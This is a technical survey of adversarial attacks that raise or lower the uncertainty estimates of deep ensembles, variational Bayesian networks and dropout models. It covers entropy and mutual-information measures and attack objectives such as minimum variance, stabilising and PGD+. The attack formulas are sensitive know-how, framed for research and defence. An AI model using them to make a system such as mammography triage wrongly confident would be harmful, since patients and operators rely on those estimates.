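# Adversarial attacks on the uncertainty estimates of deep ensembles and variational Bayesian neural networks

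## How ensembles and variational networks produce an uncertainty estimate

An adversarial attack on an uncertainty estimate is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model's output look more or less certain than it otherwise would. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns label attacks, which try to make the model predict a wrong class. An attack on uncertainty instead targets the number that users consult when they decide how far to trust a prediction. An over-confidence attack lowers this uncertainty estimate, and an under-confidence attack raises it. Deep ensembles and variational Bayesian neural networks are two common ways to produce the estimate. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks of the same design, each trained separately from a different random start. A variational Bayesian neural network (a variational network, for short)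 has weights that follow a fitted probability distribution, and it averages the predictions made with different weights drawn from that distribution.

An uncertainty estimate can determine who reads a medical image. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes a retrospective study of more than 41,000 mammograms from the Dutch breast cancer screening programme. An AI system computed a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty for each mammogram. According to the medical news site Healthcare in Europe, the system classed an exam as normal when both values were low, and recalled the woman for further tests when the probability was high and the uncertainty low. Two radiologists read all other exams. With an entropy-based uncertainty measure, the strategy detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per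 1,000 exams, close to the rates of ordinary double reading, and cut the radiologists' workload by 38%. The strategy is not in routine use, and one of the researchers said "we're not there yet" in a Radiological Society of North America press release about sending women home on the AI's assessment alone.

The study did not include an attacker, but suppose someone could alter the image files slightly before the system read them. The attacker could lower the uncertainty of a doubtful exam with a low score, so that the system filed it as normal and no radiologist saw it. Raising the uncertainty of many ordinary exams would send them all to double reading and eliminate the saving in work. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) give a similar medical example, in which inflated uncertainty about tumour images creates needless work for the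 doctor. They also describe a crowd-counting tool for the police, where an attacker who lowers the reported uncertainty could lead officers to rely on an undercount.

### Averaging over members

A classifier for K classes outputs K probabilities that sum to one. A single network can give an even split when the image itself is ambiguous, but one set of probabilities offers no way to see how much the answer depends on which weights training happened to produce. Deep ensembles and variational networks both get at this by computing the probabilities several times with different weights. Call each set of weights a member, and let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k for the input x. The predictive distribution is the average over the M members:

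p̄(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)

In Bayesian statistics this average stands in for an integral. The posterior distribution p(θ | D) describes which weights θ are plausible given the training data D, and the exact prediction averages the network's output over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, call this the posterior predictive distribution. It has no closed form for a neural network, so one draws weights from an approximate posterior and averages the resulting predictions. Ledda and colleagues treat a deep ensemble as another approximation to the integral, whereas its inventors presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative. The formula for p̄ is the same under both views, so an attacker can compute the same quantities from it.

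### Training a variational network

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that reflects no data, and updates it on the training set. Since nobody can compute the resulting posterior exactly for a neural network, variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions and searches it for the distribution q(θ) closest to the posterior. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the quantity to maximise as

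F(q) = E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL( q ‖ prior )

where p(D | θ) is the probability of the training labels under weights θ. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The expectation measures how well weights drawn from q fit the training labels. The divergence is the price of moving q away from the prior. Maximising F works because log p(D), a constant, equals F(q) plus the divergence from q to the true posterior. Whatever F gains, that divergence loses.

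Training then looks much like ordinary training. Each step draws weights from q, computes the loss on a batch of images, and adjusts the parameters of q by gradient descent. At test time the user draws M sets of weights from q, and each set defines one member.

The most common variational family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight has its own mean and standard deviation and varies independently. This doubles the number of parameters. A Gaussian with unrestricted correlations is impractical because, for a network with a million weights, the covariance matrix has about half a trillion distinct entries. A low-rank Gaussian is a compromise whose covariance is a diagonal matrix plus the product of a narrow matrix and its transpose, so the weights can vary together along a small number of directions. Function-space variational inference, which Feng and colleagues include as the state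 of the art, formulates the optimisation over the functions the network computes instead of over its weights.

None of these methods is guaranteed to reach the true posterior. Feng and colleagues point out that a guarantee would require a convex objective and a family of distributions that contains the posterior, and neural networks normally meet neither condition. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as a reference, a sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. HMC is practical only for networks of up to a few hundred thousand parameters, far smaller than most image classifiers.

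The settings can keep q very close to a single network. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. They train a mean-field network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 per weight, but q starts with a standard deviation of 0.01. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, they centre both the prior and the initial q on the weights of an already trained network, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.001. Training can widen q from there. A result for one variational network need not hold for another with a different prior or starting width.

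Monte Carlo dropout is a related method that takes less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user leaves it on at test time, runs the same image through the network many times, and averages the outputs. Each pass drops its own random set of units and acts as one member of an ensemble. Many authors interpret this as a simple form of variational inference. The inventors of the deep ensemble doubted that interpretation, because a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and users often fix the dropout rate in advance. They considered Monte Carlo dropout closer to an ensemble whose members share parameters. Some users also switch dropout on in a network that was trained without it, which Ledda and colleagues call dropout injection.

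### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed estimating uncertainty with a mostly standard training procedure. M networks of the same design are trained, each with its own random initial weights and its own random ordering of the training images, and their predicted probabilities are averaged. They recommended five networks as a default. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is best on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss is one. Each network trains on the whole training set, because the older practice of giving each network a random resample made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images.

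The recipe also has an adversarial training step. For each training image x with label y, the procedure makes a slightly altered copy

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y) )

where ℓ is the loss and ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the image. The formula moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. The network then trains on the sum of the losses for x and x′. With ε at 1% of the input range, a pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255 moves by 2.55. The purpose was to smooth the predicted probabilities around the training images, which is a more modest aim than adversarial training as a defence.

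Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described adversarial training as optional, and their evidence for it was mixed. It improved results at every ensemble size on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added networks. Later work often omits it. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe a five-member ensemble that relies only on random initial weights and randomness in training. The description of the ten-member ensemble in the *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues doesn't mention adversarial training either. The *probly* ensemble for ImageNet also starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, so its networks differ only because of randomness in training. An attack's success against one of these simpler ensembles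 does not show that it would succeed against one trained with the full 2016 recipe.

### The measures and a two-member example

Given the members' probabilities, there are several ways to turn them into one number. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k). It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest, at ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Four measures recur in the attack literature:

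- **Predictive entropy**, H(p̄), is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It serves as the measure of total uncertainty.
- **Expected entropy**, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), is the average of the members' own entropies. It serves as the measure of uncertainty in the data, also called aleatoric uncertainty, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.
- **Mutual information** is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It equals (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), the average divergence of the members from their mean, and so it measures their disagreement. It stands for uncertainty about the model itself, or epistemic uncertainty.
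- **Predictive variance**, (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))², also measures disagreement, by squared distance.

An example with two members and two classes shows how the entropy of the average prediction differs from the mutual information. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Each member's own prediction has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the mutual information is zero because the members agree.

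| Members | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

A system that thresholds predictive entropy treats the top two rows alike, while one that thresholds mutual information treats the bottom two alike, even though one of those is a 50/50 prediction and the other is fairly confident.

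Mutual information also cannot exceed ln M, where M is the number of ensemble members. An ensemble of five can therefore reach at most 1.61 nats, while predictive entropy on a ten-class problem can reach 2.30. This limit does not affect a variational network with 100 draws on ten classes, because ln 100 is greater than 2.30. The same value of mutual information can therefore be near the maximum for one model and in the middle of the range for another.

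The split into data uncertainty and model uncertainty has critics, and Hofman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the entropy measures lack some desirable properties. They show that different loss functions give different decompositions of this kind. Log loss gives the entropies above, and squared error gives predictive variance as its disagreement term. Zero-one loss, which counts errors, gives a total uncertainty of one minus the confidence score (the highest averaged probability).

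### How the measures perform on unaltered images

The best measure depends on the use. In selective prediction, the system answers only when uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects the other inputs. Hofman and colleagues prove that it is best to reject inputs in order of expected loss, and total uncertainty is the model's own estimate of that loss. They checked this with random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on a dataset of forest cover types, scoring each measure by the error rate on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rejection levels. Predictive entropy scored 0.234, expected entropy 0.243 and mutual information 0.276. One minus the highest averaged probability did best, at 0.204, as their theory implies for a task that counts errors.

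Mutual information does better at spotting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind the model was not trained on. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one; guessing gives 0.5. The same 2025 paper tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could separate its test images from three other image sets. With mutual information, the deep ensemble scored between 0.856 and 0.872, and Monte Carlo dropout between 0.829 and 0.837. With predictive variance, the ensemble scored slightly lower, between 0.846 and 0.868. The gap was much wider for an ImageNet network with dropout tested on images of house numbers, where mutual information scored 0.969 and predictive variance 0.580.

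This comparison covered three measures of disagreement but not predictive entropy, so it does not show that mutual information is better than every alternative. The authors warn that the ranking may depend on the choice of unfamiliar images. The ensemble also did not always score highest. On photographs of places, a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network, scored 0.863, compared with 0.856 for the ensemble.

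The study had no mean-field variational network, but the *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues did, and it tested the families under a common protocol. It scored selective prediction by accuracy averaged over rejection levels, and detection of unfamiliar images by AUROC, with "near" sets that resemble the training classes and "far" sets that do not. The AUROC columns use mutual information as the uncertainty measure for the ensemble, the variational network and dropout.

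| Model | CIFAR-10: selective prediction | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: selective prediction | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (10 members) | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Variational network (100 draws) | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (100 passes) | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
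| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |

The deep ensemble leads in every column. The variational network does worse than a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it beats the single network only at selective prediction. Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from extra computation, since ensemble methods took about five hours to train on CIFAR-10 and single models about half an hour. Mutual information also does not capture all the information in the ten networks' predictions about whether an image is unfamiliar. The credal wrapper, which uses the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, scored 0.952 on the far images for CIFAR-10 with the same trained ensemble, against 0.928 for mutual information.

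These results are consistent with a 2016 test in which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The ensemble's predictive entropy on the letters rose quickly as they added networks, while Monte Carlo dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero. But the Bayesian method in that test was dropout, and neither study shows how variational training performs in general. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) applies variational training to larger models that answer questions about images. Accuracy was about the same as with standard training, but the uncertainty estimates improved. A selection rule that used more than the averaged prediction further improved results for the variational models but did not systematically help Monte Carlo dropout.

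### Small changes to the input

All of those scores assume that nobody has tampered with the images. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and keeps its size, measured in a stated norm, within a perturbation budget ε. Feng and colleagues use the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Arce and colleagues use the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255 of the full range, the L2 length of the change can reach 1.74.

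The formula that makes x′ in the ensemble recipe is also the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, which spends the whole L-infinity budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and returns to the allowed region after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ) ) )

For an L-infinity budget, the projection limits each pixel's total change to ε. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it grows longer. Both methods need gradients, which an attacker can compute with access to the weights or the ability to sample from the posterior (a white-box attack). In a label attack, L is the classification loss, and raising it makes the true class less probable. The procedure works just as well with any other differentiable function of the input, including predictive entropy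 and mutual information.

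## What the attacker optimises when raising or lowering entropy

A label attack has an obvious test of success, because every test image has a true class. No image has a true uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues therefore judge an uncertainty measure by how well it tracks errors: high values should go with predictions that are probably wrong, and low values with predictions that are probably right. An attack succeeds if it breaks that correlation. Their general formula covers both directions:

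minimise γ · U(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here U is the uncertainty measure, and γ is 1 for an over-confidence attack and −1 for an under-confidence attack. Researchers often replace U with a loss that is easier to optimise, and different losses affect the members' predictions differently.

### The two goals and what they require

In computer security terms, over-confidence attacks harm a system's integrity, because the system acts on outputs it should have withheld. They do harm mainly on out-of-distribution inputs and inputs the model gets wrong, since lowering the uncertainty of a correct prediction rarely misleads anyone. Under-confidence attacks harm availability, because they cause correct predictions to be sent for human review. If this happens often enough, people stop using the system's output.

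An attacker with white-box access can push the uncertainty of every input in the same direction without knowing anything else. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that someone could raise the uncertainty on all of a hospital's patient data without knowing any medicine. But if the uncertainty of every input fell by the same amount, a fixed rejection threshold would stop working, while the ranking of inputs by certainty would stay the same. A hospital that always reviews the least certain tenth of its cases would still review the same cases. To change the ranking, the attacker has to treat inputs differently, which usually requires knowing which predictions are correct or which inputs are out-of-distribution.

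An attacker without access to the model's weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute model. Arce and colleagues suggest averaging over several candidate models, each weighted by how plausible the attacker finds it. In their tests with substitutes, no perturbation of any size raised the predictive uncertainty in a simulated linear regression where the attacker's training data and prior differed from the defender's. But for a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, attacks on the predictive distribution transferred well when the attacker had the wrong architecture, a third of the training data, or only the seven most predictive of the eleven features.

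Whatever the attacker's aim, the result for a given input lies between the lowest and the highest uncertainty reachable within the budget. The 2024 paper by Ledda and colleagues names this range the uncertainty span, and treats every published attack as a combination of over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. (The paper's displayed definitions of the two extremes swap the minimum and the maximum, but the losses it optimises are the right way round.)

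### Making the members agree

Ledda and colleagues' 2023 paper compares three over-confidence attacks on models with several members. The minimum variance attack reduces the predictive variance directly:

minimise (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k)² − Σₖ p̄(k)²

Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of this quantity in their experiments because it worked better. The logarithm does not change the direction of a step that uses only the sign of the gradient, so the benefit was presumably numerical, because variances become very small under attack.

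This attack makes the members' predictions agree, whatever the shared prediction is. Two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have zero variance, so the attack can minimise the variance while the predictive entropy stays at its maximum. Ledda and colleagues also found that in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the attack had trouble lowering uncertainty along the edges of objects. This is probably because the prediction has to change abruptly there. Pushing all pixels towards the most common class, usually the background, removed the edges and lowered both the entropy and the variance.

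The auto-target attack instead chooses a class c, the most likely of the incorrect classes, and raises its average probability:

minimise −ln p̄(c)

Carlini and Wagner used this idea in 2017 to get past a detector that flagged adversarial images by their high variance under dropout. The attack first raises uncertainty and then lowers it. The members have slightly different decision boundaries, so as the image moves towards class c, some members switch to c before others. Disagreement peaks during the crossing, and falls once every member has switched. A made-up example with two members and two classes shows the pattern:

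| Stage | Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.423 | 0.005 |
| Crossing | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.688 | 0.125 |
| End | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.266 | 0.001 |

With a small budget, the image may never get past the decision boundary, in which case the attack raises uncertainty instead of lowering it. The result also depends on which image the attacker saves. A label attack usually saves an image once the model misclassifies it, which may be just past the boundary, where uncertainty is high. When Ledda and colleagues always saved the image with the lowest uncertainty so far, the initial rise in uncertainty disappeared.

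The last stage of the crossing also explains why a strong label attack can lower uncertainty as a side effect. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three label attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, and they reduced both accuracy and predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets.

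If the attacker does not care whether the prediction is correct, there is no reason to cross a boundary at all. The stabilising attack uses the same loss with the class ŷ that the model already predicts:

minimise −ln p̄(ŷ)

Ensemble members cannot disagree much when their average probability for a class is high. If five members give a class an average probability of 0.99, none of them can give it less than 0.95. The stabilising attack, which needs no true labels, therefore lowers predictive entropy, expected entropy and disagreement together. The minimum variance attack does not guarantee this.

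The stabilising loss is still only a stand-in for entropy. With more than two classes, the top probability and the entropy can rise together. An even split between two of ten classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the top class instead has a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine has 0.05, the loss is lower but the entropy is 1.677 nats. This mismatch disappears as the top probability approaches one. A more important limitation is that the attack reinforces whatever the model already predicts, so it makes existing mistakes look trustworthy but does not create new ones.

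### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Out-of-distribution inputs suit this kind of attack well, because any class the model predicts for them is wrong. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a system that rejects an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold τ. Their example is a self-driving car that should report high uncertainty in extreme weather unlike anything in its training images. The attacker wants the perturbed image to clear the threshold. Whether an image clears it is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so Zeng and colleagues replace it with

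minimise ℓ( f(x + δ), ŷ ), for x out-of-distribution

where f is the model, ŷ is its prediction for the original image and ℓ is a differentiable loss. With cross-entropy, this is the stabilising attack applied to a chosen set of inputs. Aiming at ŷ keeps the path short, since the model already considers that class the most likely one.

The attacker doesn't need true labels but must know which inputs are out-of-distribution. This is fairly easy for an attacker who supplies the images, but harder for one who intercepts a stream of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. The attack leaves in-distribution inputs unchanged, but it can still reverse the ranking if the out-of-distribution inputs end up with lower uncertainty. Feng and colleagues relied on this when they attacked only the out-of-distribution half of their test sets.

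### Keeping the predicted label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, set out to reverse the confidence ranking of ordinary test images. The worst case for selective prediction is a model that is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. Their attack moves the model towards that case without changing any predicted label, so someone who monitors only accuracy would see nothing unusual. In one example, the attacked network labels a pair of binoculars as a tank with more confidence than it labels an actual tank correctly.

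Let κ(x, ŷ) be the model's confidence in its predicted class. The attacker computes

x′ = x − ε · sign( ∇ₓ κ(x, ŷ) ) if the prediction is correct

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ κ(x, ŷ) ) if the prediction is wrong

and then checks the label. If the label has changed, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step size works, the image stays as it was. Because the image does not have to cross a decision boundary, very small changes are enough to do harm: the largest starting step in the white-box tests was 0.005 of the pixel range, or a little over one level out of 255. There is also no single point at which the attack succeeds or fails. It has done some damage as soon as one wrong answer ranks above one right answer.

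The choice of sign depends on the true label, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest that another accurate model could supply approximate labels. An attacker might instead choose the sign without regard to the true label, for example to make a lender's model confident whenever it approves a loan and uncertain whenever it refuses one.

Galil and El-Yaniv tried two versions of the confidence score κ in attacks on Monte Carlo dropout, which measures uncertainty by predictive entropy over many passes. The direct attack followed the gradient of that entropy. The indirect attack followed the gradient of the top class probability from a single pass with dropout switched off. The direct attack was slightly more harmful for small steps, but the indirect attack was considerably more harmful for larger ones. They speculate that the class probability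 gives better control over the distance to the decision boundary. A measure may therefore be vulnerable even if a direct attack on it fails.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also keep the label fixed, but they take many steps and accept a step only if the loss falls and the label stays the same. To raise confidence they minimise 1 − p(ŷ). To lower it they minimise the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival:

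minimise p(ŷ) − max p(k) over k ≠ ŷ

The search stops once the loss is below 0.01, so a near-tie between two classes is enough to end it. On a ten-class problem, splitting the probability evenly between two classes gives an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, while the maximum is ln 10 = 2.303 nats. An attack that lowers confidence this way may therefore reach less than a third of the maximum entropy, so its success is weak evidence of how far an attacker could raise the entropy.

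Obadinma and colleagues combine these two attacks in two other variants. The maximum-miscalibration attack raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, so it needs true labels, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. The random-confidence attack draws a target confidence between 1/K and 1 for each input and pushes the model's confidence towards it. This does less damage in theory, but the resulting scores look more natural and don't shift in a predictable direction.

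### Making the answer wrong and confident

An attacker may also want a new error that the system will accept. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ for this purpose. It has two stages of 40 steps each:

1. Starting from the original image, maximise −ln p̄(ŷ), where ŷ is the model's prediction for that image.
2. Starting from the result, minimise the predictive entropy H(p̄), staying within the original budget ε around the original image.

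The order of the stages matters because lowering the entropy of a correctly classified image would usually strengthen the correct class. After the first stage, the image is normally misclassified, so lowering the entropy strengthens a wrong class instead. The auto-target attack does something similar in a single stage, but PGD+ does not choose the wrong class in advance. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label and uses the model's own prediction instead.

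Feng and colleagues settled on a two-stage attack after finding it stronger than either 80 steps on accuracy alone or minimising a weighted sum of the two aims. Nothing in the second stage keeps the label wrong, and if the first stage fails to cross the decision boundary, the second becomes an over-confidence attack on the original prediction. Ledda and colleagues describe an earlier method, from Grosse and colleagues in 2018, that requires confidence in the wrong class to exceed 95% and uncertainty to be no higher than on the original input.

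### Aiming at a chosen distribution

Arce and colleagues give the attacker a target to aim for. In their first type of attack, the target G is a value for some average under the predictive distribution, and the attacker solves

minimise ‖ E[ g(x′, y) ] − G ‖² over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The function g can be anything whose average matters to the attacker, such as the market value of a wine of quality y. For a classifier, g turns the class y into a one-hot vector, which has a one in that class's position and zeros elsewhere, so the average of g is p̄. The attacker sets the target G to the uniform vector, with 1/K in every position, to raise the entropy, or to a one-hot vector to lower it.

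In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua argue that Bayesian models have a larger attack surface because an adversary can target either point predictions or the full predictive distribution. Their second type of attack moves the full distribution towards a target distribution q by minimising KL( q ‖ p̄ ). The choice of target matters a great deal in regression, where two distributions can have the same mean but very different spreads. In classification, the class probabilities p̄ already are the full distribution, so both types of attack have the same ideal end point and differ only in how they measure the distance to it.

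The difference in distance still affects how well the attack works. For a one-hot target on the predicted class, the KL loss is −ln p̄(ŷ), the same as the stabilising attack. For a uniform target the two losses are

squared distance: Σₖ p̄(k)² − 1/K

KL divergence: −ln K − (1/K) Σₖ ln p̄(k)

When a single network gives one of ten classes a probability close to one, the slope of the KL loss with respect to that class's score (the number the network computes before converting scores to probabilities) is close to 0.9. The slope of the squared distance is close to zero, so an attacker who uses it and takes steps proportional to the gradient barely changes the input. This may explain why, for a variational network trained on handwritten digits, Arce and colleagues found the KL attack better than the squared-distance attack at raising entropy on digits, where the network starts out confident. The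 two attacks performed similarly at lowering entropy on letters.

Ledda and colleagues described the under-confidence attack in their 2023 paper but did not implement it. In their 2024 paper they implemented it by minimising cross-entropy to the uniform vector, which equals the KL loss above plus a constant. The logarithm in this loss gives great weight to classes with almost no probability, so the attacker can lower the loss substantially while barely raising the uncertainty that users see. On a ten-class problem, for example, raising one class's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ lowers the loss by 0.92 but adds only about 0.001 nats of entropy.

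### Total uncertainty and disagreement

A uniform target fixes the average prediction but not the individual members' predictions. Suppose two members both predict (0.9, 0.1), so that the predictive entropy is 0.325 nats. The attacker can reach an average of (0.5, 0.5) by flattening both predictions to (0.5, 0.5), or by changing one to (0.1, 0.9) and leaving the other unchanged. Both attacks raise the predictive entropy to 0.693 nats, but the first leaves the mutual information at zero, while the second raises it to 0.368 nats.

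The same thing happens with more classes, although the number of members then limits how much of the uncertainty can come from disagreement. For five members and ten classes:

| What the five members predict | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives 0.1 to every class | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |
| Each splits evenly between two classes of its own | 2.303 | 0.693 | 1.609 |
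| Each is certain of a different class | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |

If five members are each certain of one class, their average prediction gives probability to at most five classes, so it can't reach the ten-class maximum entropy of 2.303 nats. Reaching that maximum requires at least some members to become less certain.

The gradients show why attacks on predictive entropy and on mutual information are different attacks. If member m's probability for class k rises slightly, the two measures change at these rates:

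predictive entropy: −(1/M) ( ln p̄(k) + 1 )

mutual information: (1/M) ln( pₘ(k) / p̄(k) )

The rate at which predictive entropy changes with a member's probability for a class depends only on the average probability, so it is the same for every member. Maximising predictive entropy shifts probability towards classes with a low average, through whichever members respond most to the change in the image. The corresponding rate for mutual information is positive where a member gives a class more probability than the average does, and negative where it gives less, so maximising mutual information drives the members' predictions further apart. If the members agree exactly, these rates are all zero and the attacker has no gradient to follow, though starting from a random point within the perturbation budget may make their predictions differ.

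The choice between predictive entropy and mutual information affects what a test can establish. An attack that raises predictive entropy by flattening every member's predictive distribution makes a system that thresholds predictive entropy flag many more inputs. The same attack would not raise mutual information, and might lower it if the members disagreed slightly to begin with. When two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the predictive entropy is already at its two-class maximum, but an attacker can still raise the mutual information from 0.368 to 0.693 nats by making each member certain of the class it already favours.

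Lowering uncertainty is simpler than raising it in one respect. Neither part of predictive entropy can be negative, so an attacker who drives the total to zero drives both parts to zero. Removing disagreement alone does not bring the total to zero, as the minimum variance attack shows. Minimum variance is the only objective above that acts directly on disagreement, and it lowers disagreement rather than raising it. Feng and colleagues attacked only total uncertainty because they found no advantage in using model uncertainty for rejection. Their results and those of Arce and colleagues therefore do not directly measure how far an attacker can raise disagreement.

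*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement in an ensemble reflects how training went more than what the model does not know. It proves, under stated assumptions, that disagreement tends to zero as training continues, even if the uncertainty it is meant to measure stays the same. When the training objective doesn't determine the prediction, disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. If this is right, low mutual information on a clean image may be misleading even before an attack, and a comparison of attacks on two ensembles could partly reflect how long each one trained.

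### Which part of the uncertainty can move

In regression, a model often assumes that the noise in the data is the same for every input. The attacker then has only the model's own uncertainty to work with. For Bayesian linear regression with a known noise variance σ², Arce and colleagues write the predictive variance as

xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x + σ²

where Λ⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients, which shrinks as the training set grows. Changing x affects the first term but not σ².

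In their simulation, with two independent inputs of standard deviation 1 and a noise variance of 1, the attacker tried to quadruple the predictive variance. With 700 training points, the first term of that variance is roughly ‖x‖²/700, so the attacker would have to move x about 46 standard deviations from the centre of the data. They expected such attacks to fail, so they switched to ten training points, which makes the model's own uncertainty larger. The successful perturbations mostly pointed away from the training data. Even with ten points, a perturbation of length 1 did not fully reach the target for a point in the middle of the data.

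More data does not always protect the model. When Arce and colleagues gave the two inputs a correlation of about 0.98, the attack raised the variance even with 1,000 data points. Strongly correlated inputs leave some directions with almost no training data, so the coefficients are poorly determined there. The attack also shifted the mean prediction, which was meant to stay fixed.

A classifier's expected entropy is computed from its members' class probabilities, which change with the image, so an attacker can change both the data part and the model part of the uncertainty. Even with a single network, where there is no disagreement between members, an attacker can move the prediction from near-certainty to an even split between classes. More training data may shrink the model part, but the data part can still change with the image, unlike in regression with a constant noise variance, where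 it is fixed.

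## Computing the attack through many networks, and errors that hide weakness

Every objective so far depends on the averaged prediction or on the members' separate predictions, so the attacker has to compute gradients through several networks. With a five-member ensemble, the attacker runs the image through the same five networks at every step. The averaged prediction p̄ is then a differentiable function of the image, and its gradient is exact. Each step takes about five times as much computation as it would for one network.

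A variational network has no fixed list of members, so the attacker draws a few sets of weights from the fitted distribution q, computes the gradient through those, and draws new ones for the next step. Each gradient is therefore an estimate with random error. When the user classifies the altered image, the system draws weights again, and the attacker has not seen these. If the operator instead drew 100 sets of weights once and stored them, an attacker who obtained the file could treat the variational network as an ensemble of 100.

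### The gradient of an averaged prediction

Most of the losses above contain the logarithm of an averaged probability. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of what is inside it, divided by what is inside it. Since ∇pₘ(k) equals pₘ(k) ∇ ln pₘ(k), this gives

∇ ln p̄(k) = Σₘ wₘ ∇ ln pₘ(k), with wₘ = pₘ(k) / Σⱼ pⱼ(k)

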